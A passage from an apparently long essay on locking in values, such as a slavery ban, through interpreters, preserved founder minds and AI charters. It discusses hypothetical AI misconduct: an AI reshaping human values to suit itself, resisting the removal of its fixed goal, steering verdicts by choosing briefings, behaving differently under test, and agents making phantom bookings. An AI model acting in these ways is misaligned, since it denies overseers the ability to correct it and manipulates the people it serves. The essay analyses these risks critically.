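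Still, officials have a legal duty to carry out even a wrong ruling by the highest court, so the law requires them to do something that the law, correctly read, forbids. Hart accepted that a game can survive only so many bad rulings. If the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule and the players go along with it, they have started playing a different game, "scorer's discretion", without deciding to.

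So the distinction depends on people other than the scorer knowing the rule and being able to do something about repeated mistakes. The United States has had many such people. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final". *The Claim of Judicial Finality in the United States* (Fisher, 2022) argues that this is clever but false, because the Court often doesn't have the last word, partly as a result of its own mistakes. The history of slavery supports this view. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. Congress banned slavery in the territories anyway in 1862, and the Fourteenth Amendment reversed the ruling on citizenship in 1868.

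If a dominant institution obeyed its interpreters, there would be no rebellious Congress to resist them. People might notice the first bad rulings and complain. But after enough generations, most people would know the founders' ban only through what the interpreters had said about it, and nobody would be left to notice that the rulings were wrong. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* describes a middle position, in which authoritative interpreters make law but are bound by rules of interpretation. Many of those rules are social conventions, which is a problem for a plan that is meant to work without relying on what later people believe.

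### How interpreters keep old texts alive

Suber thinks that interpretation can amend a law as well as add to it. Judges amend a law when they read an unstated exception into it, when they weaken a stated qualification, and arguably whenever they depart from what people understood the law to mean when it passed. A constitution is then not quite supreme, because whoever has authority to interpret it can change it, including its amendment clause. For example, a court might in effect repeal an unamendable ban on slavery by ruling that "unamendable" has an implied exception for emergencies.

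Suber also describes this power as a safety valve. Without it, everyone unhappy with the constitution would have to lobby, seek a formal amendment, or turn to violence. The United States adopted no amendments between 1804 and 1865, or between 1870 and 1913. People may have been content, the procedure may have been too hard, or judges may have made enough changes to reduce the demand for amendments. The last possibility complicates Madison's argument that people consent to an old law when they leave it alone, because they may be consenting to the law as judges have interpreted it.

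Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, and flexible judges may help a rigid text in the same way. This leaves founders with an awkward trade-off. A court that allowed no flexibility might provoke a revolt against the ban, while one that allowed a lot might keep the ban's wording but not its meaning.

### When people should defer

It might make sense to obey an interpreter even if it can be wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when obedience makes sense in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His normal justification thesis holds that one person usually has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by judging those reasons herself. For example, a patient has reasons to get well, so her doctor's instructions have some authority over her if she is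 more likely to get well by following them than by choosing her own drugs.

Raz combined this with two other claims. An authority should base its orders on the reasons that apply to the people it commands, much as an arbitrator should decide a dispute on the merits of each side's case. Once it has decided, its order replaces those reasons in their thinking. If the patient weighed the doctor's opinion against her own hunches, she would repeat many of the mistakes that the doctor was supposed to prevent.

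On this account, authority varies with the subject and with the person being asked to defer. A government may know more than most citizens about which drugs are safe, but less than an expert pharmacologist, who then has less reason to defer to it on that subject. An official can also gain or lose authority as circumstances change.

Suppose a preserved drafter of the slavery ban has ruled on hard cases for a thousand years, started afresh for each one, and a citizen has to decide whether to accept the ruling on the accountant. The drafter probably knows better than anyone what the drafters meant by slavery. But the citizen's reasons concern how she ought to treat the copies, and she has lived among emulated people all her life, while the drafter heard of them an hour ago. Raz's thesis supports deferring to the drafter about what the drafters intended, but it supports obeying the ruling only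 if following those intentions is also the best way for her to treat the copies properly.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this changes over time. Suppose the drafter is right in 95% of familiar cases and 55% of new ones, and an ordinary citizen is right in 75% of both. Citizens do much better by deferring at first, when nearly every case is familiar, but they do better by judging for themselves once more than half the cases are new. Deferring only on familiar cases would be better than either policy, but someone would then have to decide which cases count as familiar.

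Founders could answer that an interpreter is useful even when it knows no more than anyone else. If half the inspectors treat the copies as slaves and half as employees, nobody can plan, and a single ruling would be better than letting each group follow its own view. Raz accepted that the need to coordinate can justify authority. But almost any competent interpreter could meet that need, so it doesn't justify making a particular interpreter permanent.

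Citizens may also struggle to tell when the interpreter no longer deserves their obedience. They are supposed to stop weighing the reasons themselves, and after centuries without practice they may be bad at it. Raz's partial answer was that people can spot clear mistakes without redoing all the reasoning. For example, if a long sum contains whole numbers and a single decimal, a whole-number answer must be wrong, though perhaps only by a fraction. An answer that was thousands out might look normal until somebody repeated the sum. Similarly, citizens can catch a ruling that approves a slave market, but they might miss a subtle misreading of "consent" that does more damage.

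Raz's thesis is uncomfortable for those who want to leave values open, because an AI system that really did judge moral questions better than people would seem to have authority over them, whatever the founders had wanted. Raz later added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is plausibly one of these matters, but choosing whether to keep slaves is not, because a mistake harms the slaves.

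### Rabbis, popes and the Guardian Council

Religious and political communities have given very different answers about who should have the last word. In a Talmudic story (Bava Metzia 59b), rabbis dispute whether an oven made of separate sections, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says that it can't, and the others disagree. When he can't persuade them, he calls for miracles. A carob tree moves, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean. A voice from heaven then declares that he is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answers with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, in which he told people to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later reports that God laughed and said that his children had defeated him.

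The rabbis thus denied the author of the law any special say over what it meant. A council of emulated founders does the opposite, since its purpose is to let the founders decide what their values mean. The rabbis' reasoning also shows how an interpreter can establish its own authority. The words about the majority come from Exodus 23:2, which in context seems to warn people against siding with a crowd to pervert justice. The majority justified its right to interpret the law with a reading that was binding only if it already had that right.

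In the Talmud's story, the majority then burned everything that Eliezer had declared pure and banished him from their company, and ruined crops and a near shipwreck followed. Yet the tradition preserved his argument. The Mishnah, the older collection of law on which the Talmud comments, explains that it records minority opinions so that a later court can rely on them. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Authority, Rabbinical*, a later court can overturn an earlier one only if it is superior "in both wisdom and number", and no court can lift a prohibition that the whole people has accepted. These rules make correction possible but difficult, because few judges want to claim to be wiser than revered predecessors.

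The Catholic Church gives the pope the power to make some decisions that nobody can reverse, but it limits this power closely. In 1870, the First Vatican Council declared that the pope is infallible when he speaks as the teacher of all Christians, uses his supreme authority, and defines a doctrine about faith or morals that the whole Church must hold. The council added that the Holy Spirit helps popes to guard the teaching they have received and doesn't reveal new doctrine to them. The only undisputed use of this power since then was in 1950, when Pius XII defined the Assumption of Mary.

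This restraint left the Church free to change its mind about slavery. In 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, stated that slavery in itself was not contrary to natural or divine law. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council listed slavery among offences against human dignity, and in 1993 John Paul II used that list to illustrate acts that are always wrong. If a pope had infallibly defined the 1866 position, his successors could have condemned slavery only by giving up the doctrine of infallibility.

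But someone has to interpret the limits too. In 1994, John Paul II declared that the Church had no authority to ordain women and that Catholics must hold this definitively. He didn't present this as the kind of definition described in 1870. A year later, the Holy Office's successor announced that the Church had taught the doctrine infallibly all along, through the consistent teaching of its bishops. Some Catholic theologians disputed this, but the body that made the announcement also judged theologians.

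Iran's Guardian Council shows how far an interpreter can expand its own power. Under the constitution of 1979, the Supreme Leader appoints six clerics to the council and parliament elects six lawyers nominated by the head of the judiciary. Article 98 allows the council to interpret the constitution if three-quarters of its members agree. Article 99 makes it the supervisor of elections, but the constitution does not specify what supervision involves. In 1991 the council ruled that its supervision covered every stage of an election, including approving and rejecting candidates. Parliament, whose members had by then all passed the council's screening, wrote this into the election law in 1995. Before the 2004 election, the council barred more than 2,000 people from standing, including about 80 sitting members of parliament.

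By choosing the reading of "supervision" that gave it more power, the council also gained influence over the people best placed to object. It screens candidates for the Assembly of Experts too, which chooses the Supreme Leader, who appoints half of the council. A defender could say that a supervisor has to be able to exclude candidates who don't meet the legal requirements. That reading is possible, but Hart would insist that the ruling could still be wrong.

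These cases show that the dangerous rulings are those about the interpreter's own powers, so founders should assign them to a different body. A court that enforces the slavery ban might be trusted to decide whether the accountant's copies are slaves, but it shouldn't also decide whether people who disagree with it may vote.

### How errors spread between rulings

Even an honest interpreter will make mistakes. Suppose each ruling on the slavery ban is 99.9% likely to be faithful to the founders, and each binds the next, so judges build on any mistake they inherit. The chance that the first 1,000 rulings are all faithful is about 37%. At ten rulings a year, that would take a century, and after five centuries the chance would be below 1%.

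Fresh judges who ignore precedent are just as likely to make at least one mistake in 1,000 rulings, but each mistake affects only one case, so on average about one ruling is wrong. In the binding chain, every ruling after the first mistake inherits it, and the average number affected is about 368.

Fresh judges have this advantage only if earlier rulings don't bind them. If the institution briefs each judge on past decisions and says to respect them, each ruling again builds on earlier ones, even though a different judge makes it. If the briefing leaves out past decisions, similar cases may get different rulings, and a firm that relied on last year's decision about emulated workers could lose its business this year. Human courts follow precedent largely to avoid such inconsistency.

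Correction is a less drastic remedy than forgetting. Suppose precedents bind, and each time a judge applies a faithful one there is a 0.1% chance of a misreading. Suppose also that each time a judge uses a mistaken precedent, there is a 1% chance that somebody notices and restores the original reading. In the long run, the proportion of faithful rulings settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. Without correction, it falls towards zero. This is a strong argument for preserving dissents, as the Mishnah does, and against making any ruling final for ever.

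Reducing the number of handovers also helps. Finnveden and colleagues argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that founders might prefer giving control to an AI system that only mostly shared their values, if it never had to hand over control again, to relying on a long series of imperfect transfers between generations. By the figures above, a single transfer with a 95% chance of success is safer than 52 successive transfers with a 99.9% chance each. But this assumes that the AI system's values don't change afterwards.

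An institution can also ask many judges the same question. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each judge is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the judges are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many there are.

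| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Identical copies, right 60% of the time | Independent, but one briefing in ten misleads all of them | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 68% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 88% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 60% | 90% | Almost 0% |

The last column matters for questions the founders never considered. If their upbringing makes them slightly more likely to be wrong than right about emulated people, consulting more of them makes a wrong answer nearly certain. Finnveden and colleagues propose majority votes among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, but they claim only that this would remove drift that is effectively random. That claim doesn't cover a prejudice shared by every drafter in 1990 or by every AI system from one company.

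### Whoever briefs the judge

The operator who writes a fresh judge's briefing can choose whether it opens with the accountant's consent or the nightly deletions. If the verdict depends on that choice, Hoadly would call the operator the real lawgiver.

Giving the copies different summaries, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would expose this kind of dependence, but not if the same operator writes all the summaries and wants the same answer. The third column of figures in the table shows the effect of a misleading briefing in one case in ten, with the judges otherwise independent. Adding judges can't raise accuracy above 90% in this scenario.

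Operators could also try different briefings until one wins the verdict they want. Suppose the drafter is so hostile to the firm's plan that each briefing has only a 5% chance of winning approval. If the results are independent, an operator who privately tries 50 briefings has a 92% chance of getting at least one approval, and can then announce it as the founder's ruling. Restarting the mind from storage before each hearing protects it from drift but removes its best protection against manipulation, because it can't remember the earlier hearings. A human judge would eventually get suspicious if the same lawyer kept returning with the same case.

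An operator also gains power by choosing the question. If nobody asks about emulated workers, the drafter can't object to them. The operator might ask only whether the firm has broken its contract. If there are several drafters, the operator might also choose to wake the most easy-going one.

Courts have partly solved these problems for living judges, and the institution could borrow their methods. Opposing sides could each write a briefing and answer the other's. The judge could question witnesses and order its own investigation. A public record could list every waking, every briefing and every verdict, so that nobody could hide the 49 refusals. Anyone affected by the ban, including the accountant's copies, could have the right to bring a case.

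These measures need people or machines outside the operators' control to run them. The opposing side must have its own access to the stored mind and be able to find out facts that the operators would rather hide. If one institution held all the power, it would have to create and protect its own opposition. The preserved drafter could help by refusing to rule when it had heard only one side, but it would have to take the operators' word that the second briefing came from an opponent.

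### AI charters

AI companies already face a small version of this problem, because they write rules in ordinary language for systems that must apply them to requests nobody foresaw. In a new constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to resolve unclear passages by choosing the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's stated reasons, and Claude's understanding of its broader intentions. This appeal to purpose is similar to Fuller's. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly do what is forbidden, and Claude is supposed to use its general judgement in other cases. This is close to Hart's division between core and penumbra.

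Anthropic keeps the power to revise the document and expects parts of it to look mistaken later. It collects comments on it from Claude models as well as from people. When those responsible for Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The company says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise. Under Raz's thesis, that responsibility would not be enough to justify deference, because it doesn't show that the system would act better by deferring. The arrangement is easier to defend as a temporary measure while nobody can verify an AI system's judgement, but that defence doesn't support making it permanent.

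OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by their source. Rules from OpenAI come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Within that order, the model should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. In the versions from late 2025, if two rules of the highest rank conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI revises the document and has consulted the public about it. Anyone may copy the text, but only OpenAI decides which version its models learn.

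Doing nothing is a sensible default for a chatbot, but it would work less well for an AI inspector enforcing a slavery ban, because leaving the accountant's copies at work also decides the case. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, when two rabbinic authorities disagreed, the rule was to follow the stricter opinion on laws from the Torah and the more lenient one on laws that rabbis had added. A charter's default could similarly depend on which mistake would be worse.

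Researchers have begun to measure how much a rule's interpreter matters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When GPT-4 was told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift for their safety. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

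For their main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which told a model how to choose between two answers, and reworded each as a rule for a single answer. They asked five openly available models to judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The two rules with the most disagreement, on recognising equal rights and on desiring only humanity's benefit, split the models in more than 85% of conversations.

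These figures sound worse than they are. If each of five judges independently departed from a common view 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all cases. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with the rules, so the models may have disagreed about whether an answer about computer code that never mentions equality fails to recognise it. The models were also fairly small, and the rewording turned comparisons into absolute demands. The result is still good evidence that different readers can interpret one text as different rules. All five models tended to read rules broadly, though by different amounts, and the tendency was reversed for some rules.

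He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. They tested twelve methods on the five most disputed rules, and models given no method disagreed the most or nearly the most. But the best method varied from rule to rule, and some methods made little difference.

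The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues had one model judge each case using the twelve methods in turn, and trained or prompted another to redraft the rule until the verdicts converged. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The redraft required only that it not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

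Most of the people who checked the five final redrafts saw no substantial change in meaning. But a dry account of Roman silver mines that mentions slave labour without comment satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Judges agree more on the new rule because it requires less. He et al. acknowledge that redrafting can change a rule's meaning, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the drafters' intent. A founder who cared only about agreement could end up with a ban that every judge reads the same way but that permits most of what it was meant to prevent.

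They also point out that AI training lacks many of the safeguards courts have developed. No higher court reviews a model's reading of a principle, there is usually no record of the drafters' debates, and nobody can strike out a rule for vagueness. In constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles drawn at random. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgements are used for further training. An AI system has therefore already interpreted the charter before the finished model applies it.

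This gives the company a power that no legislature has. A parliament can write a law and appoint judges, but it can't decide what the judges will think the law means. C. S. Lewis worried about people with that kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). In an essay on AI and control over the future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that Lewis contrasted traditional teachers, who passed on a standard they believed bound them as well as their pupils, with "conditioners", who stand outside all such standards and decide what sort of conscience to produce.

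Hart's scorer resembles the first kind of teacher, since he tries to apply a rule he didn't make and could get wrong. A company could train its models in the same spirit by treating its charter as an attempt to describe something it might have misunderstood. Carlsmith suspects that Lewis would be more comfortable with this than with developers who regard values as only their own preferences. But the two kinds of company might write the same charter and train models that gave the same rulings for years. They would differ only when a model reached a conclusion its makers disliked, and the makers had to decide whether to correct the model or revise their own view.

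## Whether fixing values makes AI alignment easier or harder

A company that trains an AI system on a written charter decides beforehand what the system should value. Some alignment researchers prefer value learning, in which designers give an AI the goal of serving human values, tell it roughly what those are, and leave it to work out the details by studying people. Nobody has to write a complete moral code, because more evidence should correct the AI's misunderstandings. But this approach treats human values as something that exists independently of the AI.

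### A target that the AI can move

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, questioned that assumption in 2023. He favours value learning, but points out that people's values depend on upbringing, education, religion and the media as well as on genes. A superintelligent AI would influence all of these. An AI that has to serve human values can therefore change them, deliberately or not, and then serve the changed values.

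An agent with a clear goal normally protects it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. Dearnaley thinks this tendency wouldn't protect human values, since an AI that aims to satisfy those values could change them without changing its own goal. He compares it to a person whose goal is to wear the latest fashions, and who replaces her wardrobe every year without changing that goal. The AI might even prefer people to have simple values that are easy to satisfy. The extreme case is wireheading, in which people have the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated directly and want nothing else.

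Suppose an AI designed to do what people want serves a society that has banned slavery, and it works out that everyone would be richer if emulated workers had no rights. Without breaking the ban, it could teach a generation of children to see nothing wrong with owning an emulation. Later opinion surveys would show that it was doing what people wanted.

Dearnaley compares aligning an AI with human values that it can influence to steering by a magnetic compass in a vehicle with a strong magnetic field of its own. The needle follows the vehicle, and the driver may go round in small circles. Engineers can shield a compass, but an AI can't fully obey an instruction to leave human values alone, because doing anything useful will affect what people want. Even chess programs, which are much simpler, have changed people's attitudes to chess. To separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, designers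 need a reference point that the AI can't shift. This is the main reason to think that fixing some values would help with alignment.

### Where to put the anchor

Dearnaley would first exclude values instilled in people by damaging them, for example through lies, terror or addiction. This rules out wireheading but still leaves a very wide range of values, because undamaged people have held very different ones.

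There are two problems with looking for humans' true values on the savannah, where they evolved. People who grew up in a band of hunter-gatherers would know very little about philosophy. Hunter-gatherer societies also differ widely, so this approach wouldn't identify a single set of values.

Designers could instead ask what people would value if nobody had ever built AI. To answer that, they would have to work out a whole alternative history. A society that had decided against AI would probably also be more cautious than ours, so its values would differ from ours for a reason unrelated to AI's influence.

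The values people hold just before superintelligence arrives would be much easier to study, because the internet has recorded them in detail. Dearnaley objects that these people will never have lived with brain emulation or extensive genetic engineering, so their opinions about such things will be naive and will become less useful as technology moves on. He also finds it presumptuous for one generation to permanently privilege its own views, including its prejudices.

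Averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived would favour the present less. About one in fourteen of those people is alive today, so recent opinion would still have a fair amount of weight. But most of the others lived before modern science, and many held views about race and sex that people now reject. The average would also poorly protect a ban on slavery, because people in most past ages accepted slavery. And the AI would have to discover what people thought in, for example, North America near the end of the last ice age.

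Dearnaley also suggests using imaginary societies to judge values. The AI would predict many possible histories that start from the present with small random differences, discard those that end in disaster, and aim for values that the remaining societies would rate highly. If those societies all followed the same rule, they would become similar, and the AI would be consulting near-copies of one society. Otherwise, they might drift so far apart that their opinions of one another would mean little.

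Dearnaley has more confidence in evolved dispositions. He assumes that human genes relevant to values have changed little in 300,000 years, so people could use the likes and dislikes those genes produce, such as pleasure in happy children, kittens and gardens, to help choose between possible cultures. This works only while the genes stay the same. He expects that within a century of superintelligence, engineers could turn a human into something close to a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that cares only about making paper clips. This might happen through a long series of changes that each seemed sensible to the people making them. He compares leaving this to chance with playing Russian roulette indefinitely.

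His own tentative proposal, which he calls evolved-values learning, is that the AI would serve the values people have at the time and use their evolved instincts to break ties. Values altered by genetic engineering would count only if the altered people could survive and compete in some real habitat with Stone Age technology. Values that came from brain implants would never count. Humanity could still change, but only in ways that evolution might have produced.

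Dearnaley tests this on two cases. In the first, a society edits out psychopathy, which some psychologists think is largely genetic and which he supposes affects 2% to 4% of people. A psychopath born later would do very well among so many trusting people, so the change would not be evolutionarily stable, and the AI would have to keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. In the second, people edit themselves to dehumanise only enemy groups that dehumanised somebody first. They could still defend themselves and would outcompete unaltered humans, so the AI would accept their more peaceful values.

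Competitive success on the savannah, however, is a strange test of whether values are good. Slaveholders and abolitionists had much the same genes, and a society that kept slaves could survive with simple technology. Dearnaley's anchor might stop people from becoming paperclip maximisers, but it would leave them free to bring back slavery. He isn't confident in it himself. He presents it as what he would say at a final meeting before a superintelligence's release, after losing the argument that nobody was ready.

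### What an anchor costs

Suppose a single number represents a society's values. It starts at 0 and follows a random walk with steps of about 1 unit a century. After 100 centuries it is typically about 10 units from 0, the square root of 100. If an anchor at 0 halves the existing distance each century before the new random step, the typical distance levels off once the anchor's pull offsets the random drift. Halving the distance quarters its square, so if *v* is the square of the typical distance, it levels off when *v* = 0.25*v* + 1. This gives a typical distance of about 1.2 units, however long the society lasts.

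Suppose that values also improve steadily by 0.1 units a century, perhaps because people learn from their mistakes. Without the anchor, they would improve by 10 units over 100 centuries. With it, they stop improving at 0.2 units (0.1 ÷ 0.5), where the pull back each century equals the step forward.

| Share of the distance removed each century | Typical random spread after 100 centuries | Improvement after 100 centuries |
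|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A weak anchor reduces drift and improvement by similar proportions, but a strong one reduces improvement far more than it reduces drift. In the long run, improvement is inversely proportional to the strength of the pull, while the spread is inversely proportional to roughly its square root. Halving the spread therefore reduces improvement by about three-quarters. If there is no steady improvement to lose, someone who is happy with the starting point should choose the strongest anchor available, but someone who expects moral progress should want a weak one or none. The anchor's position matters too, because one set in 1790 would have permanently pulled society back towards slavery.

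The AI could avoid the worst of this by using an anchor that follows society, such as the average of people's values over the last few centuries. Dearnaley replies that this only slows the drift. If the pull stays at 50% but the anchor moves a tenth of the way towards current values each century, the long-run spread grows at a sixth of its original rate. Values would then take about 3,600 centuries, instead of 100, to spread 10 units.

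Dearnaley concludes that an anchor on values has to be part of the AI's permanent goal if it is meant to last. If people later wanted to remove it, a superintelligent AI would successfully resist them, probably by steering society away from the idea before anyone had decided on it. He calls this a "posthumous veto" for the generation that chose the anchor. He sees no rational way to decide whether to install one, and expects people to divide about evenly according to how much they like novelty.

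### An easier version of the problem

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people who wanted to lock in values would have to solve only "a relatively simple version of the alignment problem". They argue that AI of roughly human ability would be enough to run the institution preserving those values, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

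The institution's AI would also have no competitors. A company today can't easily adopt a safety method that makes its AI ten times as expensive if a rival will sell a cheaper one. A dominant institution could forbid unaligned AI and then spend years studying the internal workings of a single system before using it. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders', because one imperfect handover may lose less of those values than many handovers would.

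Finnveden and colleagues think this easier problem is probably solvable. That is plausible once an institution is dominant, but it has to become dominant first. If the major powers agreed to set up the institution together, they might avoid the harder problem. A country that got there by winning a technological race would have built its AI under pressure to take shortcuts. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that if AGI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time left to solve it, in which case they expect misaligned AI to end up in control.

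Most of the advantage comes from dominance and patience and has little to do with fixed values. A world government conducting a long reflection could also ban unsafe AI and take its time. Fixed values do make testing simpler, though. An AI inspector that enforces an unchanging slavery ban can take the same test in its first year and its five-hundredth, and a worse result means something has gone wrong with the inspector. If the society's values are open to change, the right answers may have changed too, so the examiners have to work out whether the AI has changed or the public's values have.

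### Deference requires alignment first

Founders could tell an AI to do whatever their preserved minds decide, instead of specifying any values. This would make the goal much shorter to state, but it wouldn't make the AI any more trustworthy. The AI would still have to understand the instruction as the founders meant it and be motivated to carry it out. If its only goal were to get the right verdict on record, it could choose whichever briefing made the preserved minds most likely to approve its plans. Storage keeps a mind from changing, but the AI could influence it each time it was consulted, much as the vehicle's magnetic field acts on the compass in Dearnaley's comparison.

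A sufficiently capable AI might not need to wake the drafter, because it might be able to predict the drafter's answer. This idea came up in an online exchange after a group of researchers argued that people must stay involved in deciding whether an AI's values are acceptable, perhaps through expert panels and careful deliberation. A commenter replied that a committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict on any proposal and act on that. If the prediction is accurate, the committee has no reason to meet. The commenter thought this might even be safer, because an AI can manipulate a real committee more easily than one that exists only as a step in its own reasoning.

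The researchers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They accepted that people could do less once testing had shown this accuracy, but thought some human checks would have to continue, since values change and an AI that detects it is being tested might behave differently afterwards. The commenter's argument depends heavily on the predictions being accurate. It also gives the committee's members no way to notice if the AI stops predicting their views and starts pursuing its own goals.

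Preserved minds make the AI's predictions easier to check. A living committee has usually learned new things by the time it is asked about a case again, but the institution can restart a stored drafter with the same briefing and compare its answer with the AI's prediction. If it checks 1,000 cases at random and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the AI is wrong in fewer than 0.3% of cases like those. That would still allow up to 3,000 wrong rulings in every million, and the checks would provide little evidence about kinds of case that had never come up.

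Predictions can also change what they predict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that affects who turns out to vote. It imagines an AI so powerful that it can predict everything except how the world will respond to its use. Living committee members who knew that an AI would act on its forecast of their verdict might stop preparing for meetings, or take extreme positions to influence the forecast. A stored drafter who never learned of the arrangement couldn't react to it, but the firms and citizens who bring cases could.

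### Permanence against corrigibility

Permanent values conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct or retrain it. If an AI that enforces a slavery ban lets each new government retrain it, the ban lasts only as long as governments want it to. If the AI refuses retraining, it will also keep enforcing any mistakes made by the people who set its values.

Suppose the drafters define slavery as forcing a "human being" to work, and nobody thinks about emulations. If the AI were corrigible, people could fix the definition within a week. Otherwise, millions of emulated workers might have no protection for as long as the institution survived. A preserved drafter could explain that the definition was too narrow, but only if the stored mind was a good one. If the scan had slightly weakened the drafter's sympathy for strangers, every copy would have the same defect, and comparing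 a briefed copy with the stored original would not reveal it.

An AI that uses value learning will accept correction about what human values are, because it is unsure of them. Dearnaley points out that this willingness doesn't extend to changing the goal itself. If the goal includes an anchor, the AI will regard an attempt to move the anchor as sabotage. He mentions a design by Koen Holtman that balances an AI's incentives so that the AI neither encourages nor resists a change to its goal. Researchers disagree about whether such an AI would also maintain the balancing mechanism.

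Even if it did, Dearnaley thinks the arrangement would be temporary. People who wanted a lasting anchor would have to switch off corrigibility before their values had changed too much for them to be trusted with the decision. He suspects they would keep putting it off.

There could in principle be a best time to make an AI's values permanent. Suppose the first specification has a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each decade of use gives people a 50% chance of finding and fixing any mistake that remains. Suppose also that each decade in which the AI remains corrigible carries a 1% risk that somebody permanently installs bad values. Making the values permanent at once leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Waiting 40 years reduces it to about 5%, but waiting a century raises it to nearly 10%. On these invented figures, even a committed advocate of permanence should keep the AI corrigible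 for decades.

The calculation is too optimistic about mistakes that don't matter until after the testing period. Forty years of experience with human workers, for example, would never have exposed the gap in the definition of slavery, because the gap appears only when somebody emulates a brain.

A specification can also be right at first and fail because people respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco in 2027. Each learns to make phantom bookings so that its own users always get a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables, even though every system did what its designers had specified. An AI that treated any labour contract longer than a year as servitude could fail in a similar way, because employers would offer 364-day contracts and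 renew them indefinitely.

Trivedi and colleagues criticise AI research that treats the world as something that never reacts, and they aren't writing about lock-in. A defender of fixed values could agree with them and let interpreters revise the one-year test while keeping the ban itself unchanged. But then the AI has to accept correction about how to apply the ban, and someone has to decide which corrections really concern its application, because a government that wanted to reintroduce serfdom would describe its proposal as a correction of that kind.

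### A reason to race

If the first people to align a powerful AI can fix everyone's values permanently, coming second is a disaster. Dearnaley's imagined meeting shows how this could affect someone who would prefer to wait. He explains in a footnote that the project might go ahead over his objections because a rival laboratory might be months from releasing a superintelligence with an unchangeable goal that religious authorities had approved.

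He thinks there is hardly any reason to hurry without a rival. He compares building superintelligence in 10 years, with a 10% risk of extinction, with building it in 110 years, with a 5% risk. The delay would set back the settlement of the galaxy by a century. Over the next million years, that would reduce the total value achieved by only about 0.03%, whereas the lower risk would raise the expected total by more than 5%. These risks are hypothetical, but the two effects differ so much in size that quite different numbers would lead to the same conclusion.

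An example shows how permanence changes the incentives. Two countries are equally close to building AGI. If both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner's AI has a 95% chance of being aligned. A country that rushes while its rival is careful finishes first 90% of the time, but its AI has only an 80% chance of being aligned. If the winner's AI is misaligned, both countries lose everything.

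Suppose first that the winner can fix its values for ever, so that winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Against a careful rival, being careful is then worth 47.5 on average and rushing is worth 72. Now suppose that values stay open, so that finishing first is worth 60 and finishing second is worth 50. Against a careful rival, being careful is now worth about 52 and rushing about 48. A country that expected its rival to rush would still do slightly better by rushing too, so open values don't guarantee that both countries will be careful, but they make it possible if the two can trust each other.

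The loser could also fare better if the founders included everyone, as in coherent extrapolated volition, but countries would have to believe in advance that the winner would keep its promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by AI. It argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds up research dramatically. It also recommends spreading data centres and the production of essential chip parts across democratic countries, so that no single group can easily take control. Such measures make a permanent settlement harder for anyone to impose, including founders with good intentions.

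### Evidence from feedback between people and AI

Two recent studies examine how AI systems and their users influence one another. They are useful mainly as evidence about Dearnaley's premise that an AI which learns from people also changes them. Neither tests deliberate lock-in, since nobody in them sets out to preserve particular values, and both cover much shorter periods than a lock-in plan would.

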